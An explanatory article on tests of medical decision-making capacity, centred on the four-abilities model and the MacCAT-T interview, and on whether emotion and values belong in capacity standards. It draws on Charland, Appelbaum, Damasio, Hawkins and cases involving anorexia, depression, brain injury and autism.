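# Emotion, values and authenticity in tests of decision-making capacity

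## What capacity tests measure and what critics say they omit

Decision-making capacity, also called decisional capacity or competence, is the ability to make a particular decision well enough that others should respect it. It matters most in medicine, where a patient who has capacity may refuse an operation even if all her doctors think she needs it. If she lacks capacity, someone else, usually a relative, decides for her. Many clinicians, in the United States and elsewhere, judge capacity by four abilities: understanding the medical facts, accepting that they apply to oneself, reasoning with them, and stating a choice. Critics from philosophy and psychiatry have long argued that a person can have all four and still lack capacity, because of what she feels or fails to feel, or because the values behind her choice come from an illness or are not her own.

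Some writers use "competence" for a judge's finding and "capacity" for a doctor's, and others do the reverse. The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins treats the words as equivalent in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity* (2023), because courts often mix them and a doctor's finding often has legal force.

### Why consent needs a test

Tests of decision-making capacity became necessary with informed consent, the doctrine that a doctor may treat a patient only after telling her the relevant facts and getting her free agreement. Hawkins and Louis Charland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, trace the doctrine to a reaction in the second half of the twentieth century against doctors and researchers who made decisions for other people. Nobody disputes that infants and unconscious patients are unable to decide for themselves. The hard cases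 are people who have only some of an ordinary adult's mental powers. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, opens with a hospital patient whose capacity might be in question, a 75-year-old woman with diabetes, diseased blood vessels and a gangrenous ulcer on the sole of her foot. According to *Constructing Competence*, a study of the legal standards, whether a patient has capacity affects who chooses the treatment, whether life support stops, and whether the staff who carry out the decision risk civil or criminal liability.

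Clinicians can mistakenly take a decision from someone able to make it or leave it with someone who can't. Hawkins considers these mistakes equally terrible, because the first denies a person a valuable freedom and the second abandons a vulnerable person to likely harm. A stricter standard for capacity would lead clinicians to abandon fewer people but overrule more, and a looser one would do the reverse.

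Capacity in this sense is judged for one decision at one time. A patient may be able to agree to a blood test but unable to choose between two operations, or too drowsy to decide just after a dose of medicine but able to a few hours later. The abilities behind capacity come in degrees, but the verdict has to be yes or no because a patient either has the authority to make the decision or doesn't.

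### The four abilities

The most influential account of what to test is the four-abilities model of the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso. Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2016) recount in *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* that the model came out of American case law. Appelbaum and Grisso (1988) already listed the legal standards as four related skills in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment*. Hawkins and Charland explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that nobody derived the test from a theory of autonomy because the available theories are too abstract to guide an interview, and most are so demanding that many everyday decisions would fail them.

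*Understanding* means grasping the facts that bear on the decision: what is wrong, what the doctors propose, and what good or harm it may do. The examiner asks the patient to restate the information in her own words, since repeating it word for word does not count, and may ask her to draw an obvious implication from it.

*Appreciation* here means accepting that the medical facts are true of oneself, which is narrower than its ordinary meaning. A man with psychosis in intensive care may understand everything his doctors say and still believe that he is well and that they are not doctors. Hawkins and Charland describe a confused elderly woman who could repeat that her feet were gangrenous and that she might die, but then talked about what she would do once they healed. Disbelief does not always count against a patient. A Christian Scientist who thinks that only prayer can heal her rejects her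 doctor's view on religious grounds, and the examiner has to distinguish this from a loss of contact with reality.

Some critics use "appreciation" to mean a felt sense of what the facts mean for one's life, which is richer than the narrow version clinicians normally test. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock wrote of knowing what it would "feel" like to be in possible future states. Hawkins and Charland object that psychologists have found that most people predict their own feelings poorly, so a large part of the population would fail a test of that ability.

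The *reasoning* requirement is so modest that, in Hawkins's view, many philosophers would hardly recognise it as one. The patient must be able to consider several outcomes and see, to some extent, what each would mean for the things she cares about. *Expressing a choice* is the least mental of the abilities. It is included because some patients, for instance after a stroke, may understand and weigh everything but be unable to communicate their decision.

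### The MacCAT-T interview

Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi (1997), in *The MacCAT-T*, turned the model into an interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, which has since become the standard instrument in research. *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging*, a scoping review of work on older adults, found that it was the most frequently used measure, appearing in 22 articles. A trained examiner needs 15 to 20 minutes. The interview is semi-structured, so the examiner keeps to fixed topics and scoring rules but asks about the patient's own illness and the treatment on offer. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* gives the usual order: the examiner discloses the facts, checks whether the patient has understood and accepts them, explores how she is reasoning about the decision, and then asks for her choice.

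Each item earns 2 points for an adequate answer, 1 for a partial one and 0 for an inadequate one. Kato, Matsuoka and colleagues (2021) describe the items in *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*. Understanding is scored from 0 to 6 and has three items (the illness, the treatment, and the treatment's benefits and risks). Appreciation is scored from 0 to 4 and has two (whether the patient accepts that she has the illness, and whether she sees that the treatment might help). Reasoning is scored from 0 to 8 and has four (whether the patient names consequences, compares the alternatives, foresees effects on her daily life, and makes a final choice that follows from her own explanation). Expressing a choice is a single item.

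In an invented case that illustrates the scoring, Mr Adler, 72, has a cancerous tumour in his large bowel. His surgeon proposes to remove that section of bowel and join the ends. The examiner tells him that the operation may cure him, that it carries risks of infection and a leak at the join, and that some patients are left with a stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Without the operation, the tumour will probably grow until it blocks the bowel, though doctors can treat his symptoms. Mr Adler refuses the operation.

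| Ability | Item | Mr Adler's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Illness | He has a growth in the bowel and it is cancer | 2 |
| | Treatment | The surgeon would take out the bad piece and join up the rest | 2 |
| | Benefits and risks | It might cure him and might leave him with a bag; he forgets the leak and the infection, even after a second explanation | 1 |
| Appreciation | Illness | He has seen the scan and does not doubt it | 2 |
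| | Treatment | The operation would probably give him more years | 2 |
| Reasoning | Consequences | If he leaves it, the bowel will block and he will die sooner | 2 |
| | Comparison | The bag would be worse than dying early; he says nothing more about how the two courses differ | 1 |
| | Daily life | With a bag he would stop going to the pool with his friends | 2 |
| | Consistency | His refusal follows from what he has said | 2 |
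| Choice | Clear choice | No operation | 2 |

The patient scores 5 of 6 for understanding, 4 of 4 for appreciation, 7 of 8 for reasoning and 2 of 2 for choice. These scores alone do not determine whether he may refuse. The manual gives no total score or cut-off, although *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* notes that some researchers have proposed their own cut-offs. The examiner has to judge by combining the scores with everything else she knows about him.

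A total score would mislead. Suppose Mr Adler had insisted that the scan belonged to another man, but his other answers had been the same. His total would have fallen from 18 to 16 out of 20, which still looks good, but an examiner might reasonably have found him incapable because of that answer alone.

A single cut-off for each ability has a different problem. It ignores how hard the information is and how the patient received it, and scores depend on both. Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, interviewed 56 patients in Germany who were about to start treatment. The patients averaged 3.33 for understanding, 3.46 for appreciation and 4.84 for reasoning. Kato and colleagues interviewed 76 people with Alzheimer's disease in Japan who were about to start a dementia drug, and their averages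 were 3.5, 2.7 and 3.7. The people with dementia scored slightly higher on understanding, probably more because of differences between the interviews than between the patients. The Japanese examiners explained a short list of facts on the spot and repeated them when someone struggled. The German researchers telephoned patients who had already had their consent talk, and many of these patients did not know the stage of their disease or whether it was curable.

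Ethicists also disagree over whether the required level of ability should rise with the stakes. Some hold that refusing a safe, life-saving treatment takes more ability than accepting it, because a mistaken refusal does much more harm. Others reply that a person's abilities do not change with the stakes. If the required level does vary, no single published cutoff score could apply to both accepting and refusing the same treatment.

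### Three constraints on any test

Hawkins describes three ethical rules that have shaped thinking about capacity, although the four-abilities model does not itself state them.

Value neutrality is the rule that nobody is incapable merely because of what she values or chooses. Doctors used to take a refusal of good treatment as a sign that the patient could not decide, so the right to refuse gave patients little protection. Some patients refuse blood transfusions for religious reasons, and some would rather die than continue long-term dialysis. Most people would choose otherwise, but that does not show that anything is wrong with these patients' minds. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, an unwise decision is similarly not enough on its own to show that a person cannot decide.

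Diagnostic neutrality means that a diagnosis alone never establishes incapacity, just as value neutrality means that the content of a choice alone never does. Institutions once treated people with mental illness as unable to decide anything, but assessors must now show that the illness is impairing the particular patient's ability to make the decision in question.

The third rule, inclusivity, requires a test to count most adults as capable of making most decisions. The rule's defenders accept that, as a result, capable people will sometimes make choices they come to regret. Hawkins and Charland report in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that not being inclusive enough would be reason by itself to reject an account of capacity.

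The four-abilities model fits all of this, which is part of its appeal. It assesses how a patient reached her decision, not what she decided. Its criteria do not mention her values or diagnosis, and the threshold is low enough that most people pass. Mr Adler's surgeon may think it absurd to die for fear of a bag, but the score sheet has no place to record that opinion.

### Emotions, values and beliefs

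Critics who say that the model leaves something out may mean emotions or values, both of which differ from factual beliefs. According to Hermann and colleagues, emotions and values are both ways of evaluating things as good or bad for the person, emotions through feeling and values through more considered endorsement. In their account, a factual belief concerns how things are, and evidence can show it to be wrong.

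Mr Adler's refusal could rest on any of these. Someone may have told him that nobody with a stoma can swim, a false belief that a nurse could correct in a minute. The thought of the bag may disgust him so much that he cannot keep thinking about it. Or bodily privacy may have mattered to him all his life, and he may have arranged a good deal around it. His answers in the table would be much the same in each case. A thorough examiner would probably uncover the false belief, because understanding and appreciation both concern beliefs, but assessing these abilities does not require her to ask about the disgust or the privacy.

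Critics also disagree about what an assessor may do with a patient's emotions or values. Under a procedural standard, she considers only how the patient reached the decision, while a substantive standard also requires her to judge the content of the reasons or values behind it. The four-abilities model is procedural, so the assessor checks whether the choice serves the patient's ends as he ranks them and does not judge the ends themselves. Supporters of substantive standards reply that this ignores real conditions, such as irrational anxiety. Hermann and colleagues observe that substantive standards always carry values of their own, because someone must decide which fears and ideals are acceptable, and that they restrict pluralism to that extent.

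A capacity test can consider emotion without adopting a substantive standard. A patient who cannot stop crying may be unable to concentrate or to retain what the doctor tells her, and an assessor can note this without judging whether she has reason to cry. The existing model already registers emotion indirectly, when it impairs the four abilities. In the Japanese study, patients whose caregivers reported anxiety averaged 2.6 for understanding, against 3.8 for the rest. Sommerlatte and colleagues found no significant link between MacCAT-T scores and anxiety or depression in their smaller group. The interview has no item about the emotion itself. *Competence to Consent and Its Relationship With Cognitive Function* (Sugawara, Yasui-Furukori and Sumiyoshi, 2019) lists this among the interview's limitations.

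### Necessary but not always sufficient

Critics generally accept that a person must have the four abilities to an adequate degree to have capacity, but they argue that some people who meet this requirement still lack capacity. Hawkins defends this position, and she and Charland say that most theorists accept the requirement.

The second half of the claim is only that such people exist, so it depends on cases, and Hawkins offers two. Terence has had anorexia for two years. He knows that he is ill, dangerously thin and likely to die, and says he would rather die than gain weight. Donna, an artist who has just had a leg amputated, learns in hospital that her husband is leaving her, and refuses even routine antibiotics. Both pass the assessment and die. Hawkins built both cases from published material. She based Terence loosely on a small study of patients with anorexia, and Donna on a case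 from the physician Jodi Halpern, which Hawkins altered to remove distractions. She says such cases do occur, but that it is hard to know how often.

Each of the obvious repairs breaks one of the three constraints. If the assessor says that no one in his right mind would put thinness above life, she gives up value neutrality. If she says only that Terence has anorexia or that Donna is traumatised, she gives up diagnostic neutrality. If she says that emotion is driving Donna's choice, she gives up inclusivity, because emotion drives most people's choices, including many of the best ones. The dispute has lasted because of these conflicts. The critics need a further requirement that Terence and Donna would fail but nearly everyone else would meet.

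Any such addition can also change a patient's result only from capable to incapable, because a patient must meet every requirement on the list. Whatever critics add will reduce the number of people whom clinicians leave to make decisions they cannot make, but it will also risk overruling people who can make them.

These criticisms concern the standards for capacity, not how well the MacCAT-T measures them. Hawkins and Charland distinguish the concept of capacity, the standards that spell it out (here, the four abilities), and the instruments that check whether a patient meets those standards. An instrument can work well even if the standards it checks are wrong or incomplete. By the usual measures, the MacCAT-T is good. Grisso and colleagues gave it to 40 people recently in hospital with schizophrenia or a related disorder and to 40 matched people without mental illness. The patients did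 worse as a group on understanding and reasoning, though many did as well as the comparison group. Three raters scored half the sample. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a summary sheet in *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly* lists their agreement as 0.99 for understanding, 0.97 for choice, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation. One rater had helped create the tool, and agreement shows that raters are consistent, not that they are right, but later research has led to a general consensus that the interview does detect the four abilities. Critics can accept all this evidence and still object to the standards, because Donna would pass even a perfect test of the four abilities.

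Defenders of the model can reply that Donna has capacity and that her choice, however sad, was hers to make. Or they can reply that she lacks one of the four abilities, most plausibly appreciation, which is how Grisso and Appelbaum themselves responded to the research on anorexia. Whether the second reply works for Donna depends on how broadly appreciation is defined. She accepts every medical fact about herself. If Hawkins is right, she misjudges how her life will go once the shock has passed, and the narrow definition of appreciation doesn't cover that kind of mistake.

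## Whether a person without emotion can decide

Donna's feelings may be too strong for her to choose well. In *Is Mr. Spock mentally competent?* (1998), the philosopher Louis Charland considered the opposite case, a patient who feels nothing. Spock is the science officer in *Star Trek* who tries to decide everything by logic. When writers on capacity mentioned emotion at all, they usually treated it as interfering with thinking. Charland argued that nobody could decide without emotion, and that a definition of capacity should therefore include the ability to feel.

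### Charland's argument

Charland made this case in two articles in 1998 and restated it in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on capacity, which he wrote alone. Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. Choosing a treatment is practical reasoning, which ends in an action. Theoretical reasoning ends in a belief about what is true.
2. Facts alone cannot settle what to do. The person choosing must also care how things turn out.
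3. Only a creature with emotions cares about anything.
4. Someone without emotions therefore has no basis for choosing, however well he understands and reasons.
5. The ability to feel therefore belongs in the definition of capacity.

Charland argued at length that emotions can play this role. Charland held that research on emotion had discredited the older view that an emotion is a bodily disturbance with no content, more like a headache than a thought. Fear of an operation, for example, presents the operation as dangerous, so the fear is about something and can fit the facts well or badly.

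He then borrowed an idea from the ethicist Benjamin Freedman, who held that a competent person can give "recognizable reasons" for her choice, which others can see as reasons even if they would not act on them. Charland argued that emotions are a class of recognizable reasons. A patient who refuses surgery because she dreads it, or accepts it because she hopes to recover, has given such a reason.

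In the other 1998 article, Charland thought that appreciation, in the critics' wider sense, has an emotional part that the model's developers had not acknowledged. As he later wrote in the encyclopedia, the facts in a decision must mean something to the person making it.

The last step of the argument does not follow from the others. Consciousness is also necessary for deciding, but the MacCAT-T has no item for it, because anyone who can answer the questions is conscious. If anyone who can rank the outcomes and explain the ranking must already have enough emotion, a separate item for emotion would never change a verdict. To justify one, Charland would have to identify patients who do well on the four abilities but lack the feeling that a decision requires.

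### Mr Spock as a patient

In the television series, Spock has emotions but suppresses them, so he is not a patient without emotion. He is loyal to his crew and curious about nearly everything, and he could easily tell a surgeon which outcome he preferred.

A Spock with no emotions at all is a better test. Suppose he has Mr Adler's bowel tumour, can repeat every fact about the operation, and does not doubt that the scan is his. The examiner asks him why living with a stoma would be worse than dying early. If nothing matters to him, he has no answer. He can report that a bag would keep him out of the swimming pool, but he cannot say that this counts against having one. His explanation does not support either choice, so the examiner could probably use the MacCAT-T's consistency item to detect the problem without asking about his feelings.

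Suppose instead that he wants the operation because he has judged his scientific work worth finishing and needs more years to finish it. He still feels nothing, but now he has a preference and a reason, and it is hard to say what he lacks. Hermann and colleagues distinguish emotions from values that a person endorses on reflection, which seems to allow for someone who has only the values. Charland would answer that emotions embody a creature's basic values, so an endorsement with no feeling anywhere behind it would be empty. But in his encyclopedia entry he claims only that forming values *usually* involves emotion. That claim is plausible but too weak to show that an unfeeling person cannot decide.

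Real patients are less extreme. Hermann and colleagues describe people who stay entirely calm in the face of a life-threatening illness, and others who avoid their feelings so strongly that they hardly grasp what the illness means for them. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are disabled (anosognosia), or admit it and do not mind (anosodiaphoria), and both conditions hinder rehabilitation. One proposal would require a patient to notice her emotions, treat them as information, remember how they related to earlier situations, and judge whether acting on them would do her good. A test that demanded this much would probably break the inclusivity rule. Hermann and colleagues add that a patient may look unmoved because she has lost a cognitive ability. Someone with a damaged memory for events in her own life may be unable to picture her future.

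### Appelbaum's reply

Appelbaum (1998), who helped develop the four-abilities model, replied the same year in *Ought we to require emotional capacity as part of decisional competence?* He starts from the premise that liberal societies value choice for its own sake and assume that each person knows best what serves her. They therefore let people smoke and refuse life-saving care. They make an exception for people whose minds are so disordered that their choices are no longer meaningful. Appelbaum insists that this group must stay very small, because he thinks nothing infringes a citizen's rights more deeply than a finding of incompetence. The courts that developed the criteria over the centuries kept them narrow for this reason. Anyone who wants to add a requirement therefore has to show that it justifies the loss of freedom.

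Charland's main complaint is that the standard model has a "pernicious cognitive bias", and Appelbaum then replies that Charland may have the same bias. The charge has some force. Charland defends emotions by showing that they represent the world and supply reasons. But a patient can state her reasons, and an examiner who asks how she reached her decision will already hear them. If fear matters because it presents the operation as dangerous, then a patient who calmly believes that the operation is dangerous, and weighs the danger, seems to have everything that matters without the feeling. Charland could reply that people weigh a danger differently when they feel it than when they merely know about it. That is probably true, but it is a claim about how minds work, and an analysis of the word "emotion" cannot supply the evidence it needs.

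Appelbaum did not reject the proposal outright. He thought the ways emotions help people process information might provide a stronger argument, and that other writers had raised more troubling questions than Charland had. But he thought anyone who wanted to add emotional abilities to the list would first have to show that the change was feasible and useful.

### Damasio's patients

The best-known evidence that emotion helps people process information comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose work Charland also drew on. Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the midline at the bottom of the frontal lobes. According to Hermann and colleagues' summary of his findings, these patients keep their intellectual abilities but make disastrous decisions in complicated everyday situations because they cannot use emotional cues.

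Damasio's main example in *Descartes' Error* (1994) is a man he calls Elliot, who had a good job and a family until surgeons removed a tumour from behind his forehead, along with some damaged brain tissue. Elliot still scored high on intelligence tests afterwards, but he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort a client's papers, and he lost his job. He put his savings into a business that went bankrupt, and two marriages ended in divorce. He was denied disability benefits because the experts who examined him thought his mind was sound. Damasio noticed that Elliot told this story without distress.

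In the laboratory, Elliot could think of many ways to handle an awkward social situation and foresee what each would lead to. These abilities are close to what the MacCAT-T's reasoning items score. After one session, though, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. A patient on a ward who could list the consequences of surgery but could not settle on an answer would fail the requirement to express a choice. Elliot did make choices in his own life, however, often very bad ones. A patient who made a choice the way Elliot chose his business partners might well pass.

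Damasio's explanation is known as the somatic-marker hypothesis. When a kind of choice has hurt a person before, the thought of making it again sets off a faint bodily reaction, such as a tightening of the stomach. The reaction marks the option as bad and steers her away from it before she has finished thinking it through. In Damasio's view, the damaged region links the thought of an outcome to this reaction, so patients like Elliot must reason through every option without bodily reactions to help them rule any out.

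### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed a card game to test this. The player gets a loan of 2,000 dollars in play money and picks cards one at a time from four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. Two of the decks pay 100 dollars a card but carry 1,250 dollars in penalties over ten cards, for a net loss of 250 dollars. The other two pay 50 dollars a card and carry 250 dollars in penalties over ten cards, for a net gain of 250 dollars. The player knows none of this, and the game stops after 100 cards.

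In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues had ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage play the game. They measured how much each player's skin sweated before each choice, and stopped the game at intervals to ask what the player thought was going on. After a few losses, the healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck. At card 20 none could say what was going on, but by about card 50 all had a hunch that the high-paying decks were riskier. Seven eventually worked out why. The patients never sweated in anticipation. Three of the six worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

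Those three patients come closest in this research to the case Charland needs. They understood the facts and could explain them, yet they still chose against their own interests in the game. But they were not without emotion. In related experiments, such patients sweated after winning or losing money. They seemed to lack the feelings that come from thinking about an outcome in advance. The experiment was also very small, and the patients played for pretend money.

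Later researchers questioned what the game shows. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) repeated the game with healthy players and asked them much more detailed questions. The players knew much more about the decks than the Iowa group had supposed, and when they chose well, they could nearly always report enough to explain why. If so, their choices can be explained without a bodily signal guiding them before they knew anything.

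Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage in Humans*, found another explanation for the patients' results. In the original game, the high-paying decks win for the first few cards, so players learn to like them and must then change their minds. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. In the original game, they may have had trouble giving up a preference for decks that had begun to lose. Barnaby Dunn and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in *The somatic marker hypothesis: A critical evaluation* (2006). They complained that few experiments had shown that bodily reactions cause good choices, and concluded that the hypothesis needed more support to remain tenable.

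Elliot still runs his life badly, but these criticisms weaken the inference from his case to Charland's conclusion. If patients like him mainly have trouble changing course when the evidence changes, the ability they lack is not obviously emotional. A critic could propose adding that ability to the capacity test without mentioning feelings.

### What has answered Appelbaum since

Appelbaum had asked for a demonstration, but most of the later replies to him have been arguments. In his encyclopedia entry, Charland thought that clinical research increasingly supported including emotion and values, and that only the law's attachment to cognitive criteria, "a legal noose" around the theory, prevented it. This does not answer Appelbaum's point, because the law's caution is meant to avoid the harm of wrongly taking away someone's right to choose.

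Charland later shifted his focus from the ability to feel to the values behind a choice. In *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence* (2006), he argued that patients use their values as reasons when they weigh risks and benefits, and that the MacCAT-T measures an invalid concept of competence as long as it leaves those values out. This position is easier to defend than his 1998 one because it does not depend on whether a person without feelings could have values.

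The legal scholar Terry Maroney offered a response to the objection from law. Courts in the United States require a criminal defendant to have a "rational" as well as a factual understanding of her situation before she can stand trial, but they have mostly left "rational" undefined. Maroney (2006), in *Emotional Competence, "Rational Understanding," and the Criminal Defendant*, argues that an examiner must consider emotional as well as cognitive influences to judge whether a defendant can make the decisions a trial requires. If she is right, courts could take account of emotion by interpreting their existing standard. But the argument may not fully apply to patients, who often have to make only one decision, while a defendant has to make many over a long period.

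Barbour (2025) makes a recent version of this demand in *MAiD, Mental Disorder, and Capacity*, which discusses people with mental disorders who ask for medical assistance in dying in Canada. He calls the usual criteria excessively cognitive and wants assessors to explore patients' values and self-understanding through their life stories. Hermann and colleagues also favour a closer look at the individual case. They concede that the difficulty of measuring emotion reliably gives Appelbaum's side a challenging and perhaps conclusive argument, but they doubt that examiners should measure emotion the way they measure understanding.

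Even perfect measurements would be hard to use, because nobody has a principled way to tell emotion's good influences on a decision from its bad ones, as Hawkins and Charland admit in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. People tend to call the influence bad when they dislike the decision, which violates value neutrality. Requiring only that a person have some emotion would avoid this problem, but nearly everyone would meet that requirement, so the examiner would learn very little.

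### Good in the interview, poor at home

People with frontal brain injuries give critics a better practical argument than Spock does. Some of these patients do well in interviews and on tests but cannot manage the same matters in daily life, a pattern clinicians call the "frontal lobe paradox". A man may explain how he would cook a meal safely, then go home and leave the gas on. Community Care Inform's *The frontal lobe paradox, executive dysfunction and the Mental Capacity Act*, a guide for health and social care staff in England, links the paradox to executive functioning, the higher-level skills used to think, act and solve problems.

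The interview probably helps hide the problem. The examiner chooses the topic, presents the facts in small portions, and brings the patient back to the topic when he wanders. She does much of the planning and prompting that his injury has made difficult for him, and he loses that help when he leaves the room. The MacCAT-T has this structure, which makes it fair to patients who need support but poorly suited to finding this kind of difficulty.

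Owen, Freyenhagen and Martin (2018), in *Assessing Decision-Making Capacity after Brain Injury*, take a phenomenological approach, starting from how patients experience making decisions. In related interviews with six patients whose personalities had changed after brain injury, the group found that a patient may know about his impairments but fail to use that knowledge when he decides. They describe such awareness as not being "online". For example, a man might tell the examiner that he has spent money recklessly since his accident, but answer as if he had never said it when he is asked a few minutes later whether he needs help with his compensation payment.

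The group argues that an examiner can find this out in an interview if she asks what has gone wrong since the injury and then checks whether the patient takes it into account in the decision at hand. Under the Mental Capacity Act, capacity already depends on whether a person can use and weigh the relevant information, including his own record of failed plans, so this would not require a new emotional standard. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence went further in its 2018 guideline *Decision-making and mental capacity*, which advises assessors that they may need to supplement the interview by watching how a person with executive problems manages in real life.

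Many people without brain injuries make sensible plans and do not keep them, so an assessor who observes a patient and counts every bad outcome against him risks judging his choices by their results. She can reduce this risk by comparing what he does with what he says he wants. If he says he wants to live alone and take his insulin, but repeatedly forgets it without noticing that anything is wrong, his conduct conflicts with his own aims.

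How much the gap matters also depends on the decision. If Mr Adler had a frontal injury and agreed to surgery, the surgeon would carry out the decision, and Mr Adler's difficulty in following plans through might hardly affect it. The same difficulty could be decisive if he wanted to go home and look after his own stoma. The frontal lobe paradox is therefore good reason to think that interviews miss some people who cannot make certain decisions. It supports Charland less, because clinicians can describe most of what these patients lack without mentioning emotion.

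### Autistic patients and the usual way of deciding

Requiring emotion could also disqualify people who decide well. The lawyer Robin Mackenzie and her co-author John Watts raised this worry on behalf of neurodiverse people, particularly autistic people. Examiners who expected to see fear or sadness before a serious operation might find an autistic woman incapable because she discussed her cancer in a level voice and used a spreadsheet to choose her treatment. Autistic people do have emotions, often strong ones, but some show them in unfamiliar ways or have trouble naming them, so an examiner could easily think they felt nothing.

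Mackenzie and Watts (2011), in *Can clinicians and carers make valid decisions about other's decision-making capacities*, ask whether judgements of another person's capacity can be valid unless the tests include both emotionality and neurodiversity. They recognise that some neurodivergent people have difficulty with the emotional side of a decision, which standard tests do not reveal. They worry that examiners would take the emotions of most people as the norm.

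One reply is to compare each patient with herself. Hermann and colleagues imagine a patient whose doctor has known her for years as someone who goes by her feelings. When she faces a particular decision, she becomes distant and calculating. The change gives the doctor grounds to look more closely, as would a sudden reliance on gut feeling in a patient who had always been strictly rational. A patient who has never shown much emotion would give no such grounds. On this view, overruling her for deciding in her usual way would disrespect her as an individual.

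This protects the autistic woman, but it changes Charland's proposal. He would require everyone to have some capacity for emotion, whereas under the new rule a lifelong absence of emotion would not count against a person. Emotion becomes a warning sign rather than a requirement. Hermann and colleagues note that respecting a person's own style can conflict with any fixed minimum of feeling, but they do not say which should prevail.

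The comparison is also hard to make. A hospital doctor who meets a patient for the first time does not know how she usually decides and must rely on relatives, who may be upset about her choice. A frightening diagnosis can also reasonably change how someone thinks, so a change in style is weak evidence of incapacity on its own. After a brain injury, it is unclear which period should be the baseline. Ten years after his operation, Elliot's detached way of deciding was his usual one. His doctors would find nothing wrong if they compared him with how he was the year before, but might never again find him capable if they compared him with how he was before the tumour.

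Hermann and colleagues suggest that an assessor might interpret a lack of emotional response differently after clear brain damage than in autism. Doing so because of the diagnosis alone would break the rule of diagnostic neutrality. The assessor could instead ask how well each person's way of deciding works for that person. The autistic woman uses her spreadsheet to reach a decision, can say what the decision is for, and sticks to it unless she learns something new. Elliot lists the options but cannot choose among them, or he makes a choice that defeats his own aims and does not learn from the result. The assessor can tell them apart without finding out how much either feels.

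## Emotion that distorts a decision: depression, shock and fear

Strong emotion can damage a decision in at least three ways. It can disable attention and memory, so that the patient never takes in what her doctor tells her. It can fix her beliefs about the future so firmly that evidence no longer changes them. Or it can alter how much the risks and benefits matter to her, even though she has the facts right. An assessor who uses the four-abilities model will usually notice the loss of attention or memory but, critics argue, will often miss the other two effects.

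In *Beyond Cognition*, Bursztajn, Harding and colleagues (1991) describe a patient who seems to have had all three problems at once. A 72-year-old retired professor, in hospital with severe heart failure and an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge) in his aorta, refused surgery to remove the aneurysm. His short-term memory and concentration were poor, so he took notes when his doctor talked to him and copied the surgeon's drawing of the operation. With his notes in front of him, he could recite the risks and benefits in a flat voice. But he insisted that the operation would amount to a death sentence for him. Even if it succeeded, he said, life had no joy for him and he did not expect that to change. He denied being depressed, though for three weeks he had been tired, losing weight, waking early and enjoying nothing.

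A consulting psychiatrist learned that the professor's wife had died 15 years earlier after a minor operation that had seemed low-risk. The professor described her deadpan wit, and the psychiatrist remarked that he had sounded a lot like her when he talked about his own surgery. The professor wept, and at the next visit he reported his first full night's sleep in weeks. He was now angry about his illness, afraid of the operation and able to joke about it, and he chose to have it.

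The notes made up for the professor's poor memory. When fear or grief has damaged a patient's memory or concentration, an assessor can likewise repeat the information, write it down or come back the next day. If none of this helps, the patient fails the understanding requirement. But the notes did not change the professor's certainty that life would stay joyless, or how little a successful operation seemed to be worth to him.

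His change of mind does not prove that he lacked capacity before. People with full capacity also change their minds after a good conversation, and he may simply have had one with the psychiatrist.

### Beliefs that evidence does not change

Bursztajn and colleagues call the belief that one's mood will never change "the false premise of fixity" and consider it typical of depression. Jodi Halpern later gave a fuller account of how such a belief forms and why it lasts. Her account is based on a patient she calls Ms G, who had accepted life-saving treatment in the past but refused it after her husband left her for another woman. According to Halpern, Ms G was so certain about her future that she could no longer weigh what treatment might do for her.

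Donna, Hawkins's altered version of Ms G, shows the process more clearly because Hawkins gives so much of her history. Donna is in her mid-fifties and has had diabetes for years. She became depressed when she lost her first leg, but she responded well to treatment and adjusted fully. She has close friends, and her disability does not affect her work as an artist. She took the news of the second amputation calmly and came in willingly for the surgery. She began refusing everything except comfort care only after her husband's news. She says that if she gets an infection, the doctors should let it run its course.

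The process starts with the shock, when Donna's grief is so strong that she cannot feel any other way or imagine ever doing so. She therefore comes to believe that her life will stay as bleak as it is now. She does not notice that this belief comes from her grief, so it seems to her a plain fact. While the grief lasts, evidence does not change her mind. If a friend reminded her that she felt hopeless after the first amputation and recovered, she could agree and remain just as sure.

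Halpern calls this combination a "concretized emotion-belief complex". Someone in this state can still list and discuss her options, so she appears to be deliberating. Halpern holds that real deliberation requires thinking through the alternatives and letting evidence affect the result, which Donna is not doing.

The standard interview misses this because Donna accepts the medical facts. Hawkins adds that her grim view of the future mainly shows up as a change in what she wants. Above all, she wants to stop feeling so abandoned, and refusing antibiotics serves that wish, so her reasoning also passes.

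The model has slightly more room for emotion than critics sometimes suggest. In their systematic review *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013) point to a note in the MacCAT-T's scoring rules. If severe depression or mania strongly influences a patient's failure to acknowledge that treatment could help, an examiner may score the patient 0, even without a delusion. The professor might have lost points under this rule, since he called the operation a death sentence. Donna would not, because she never denies that antibiotics work.

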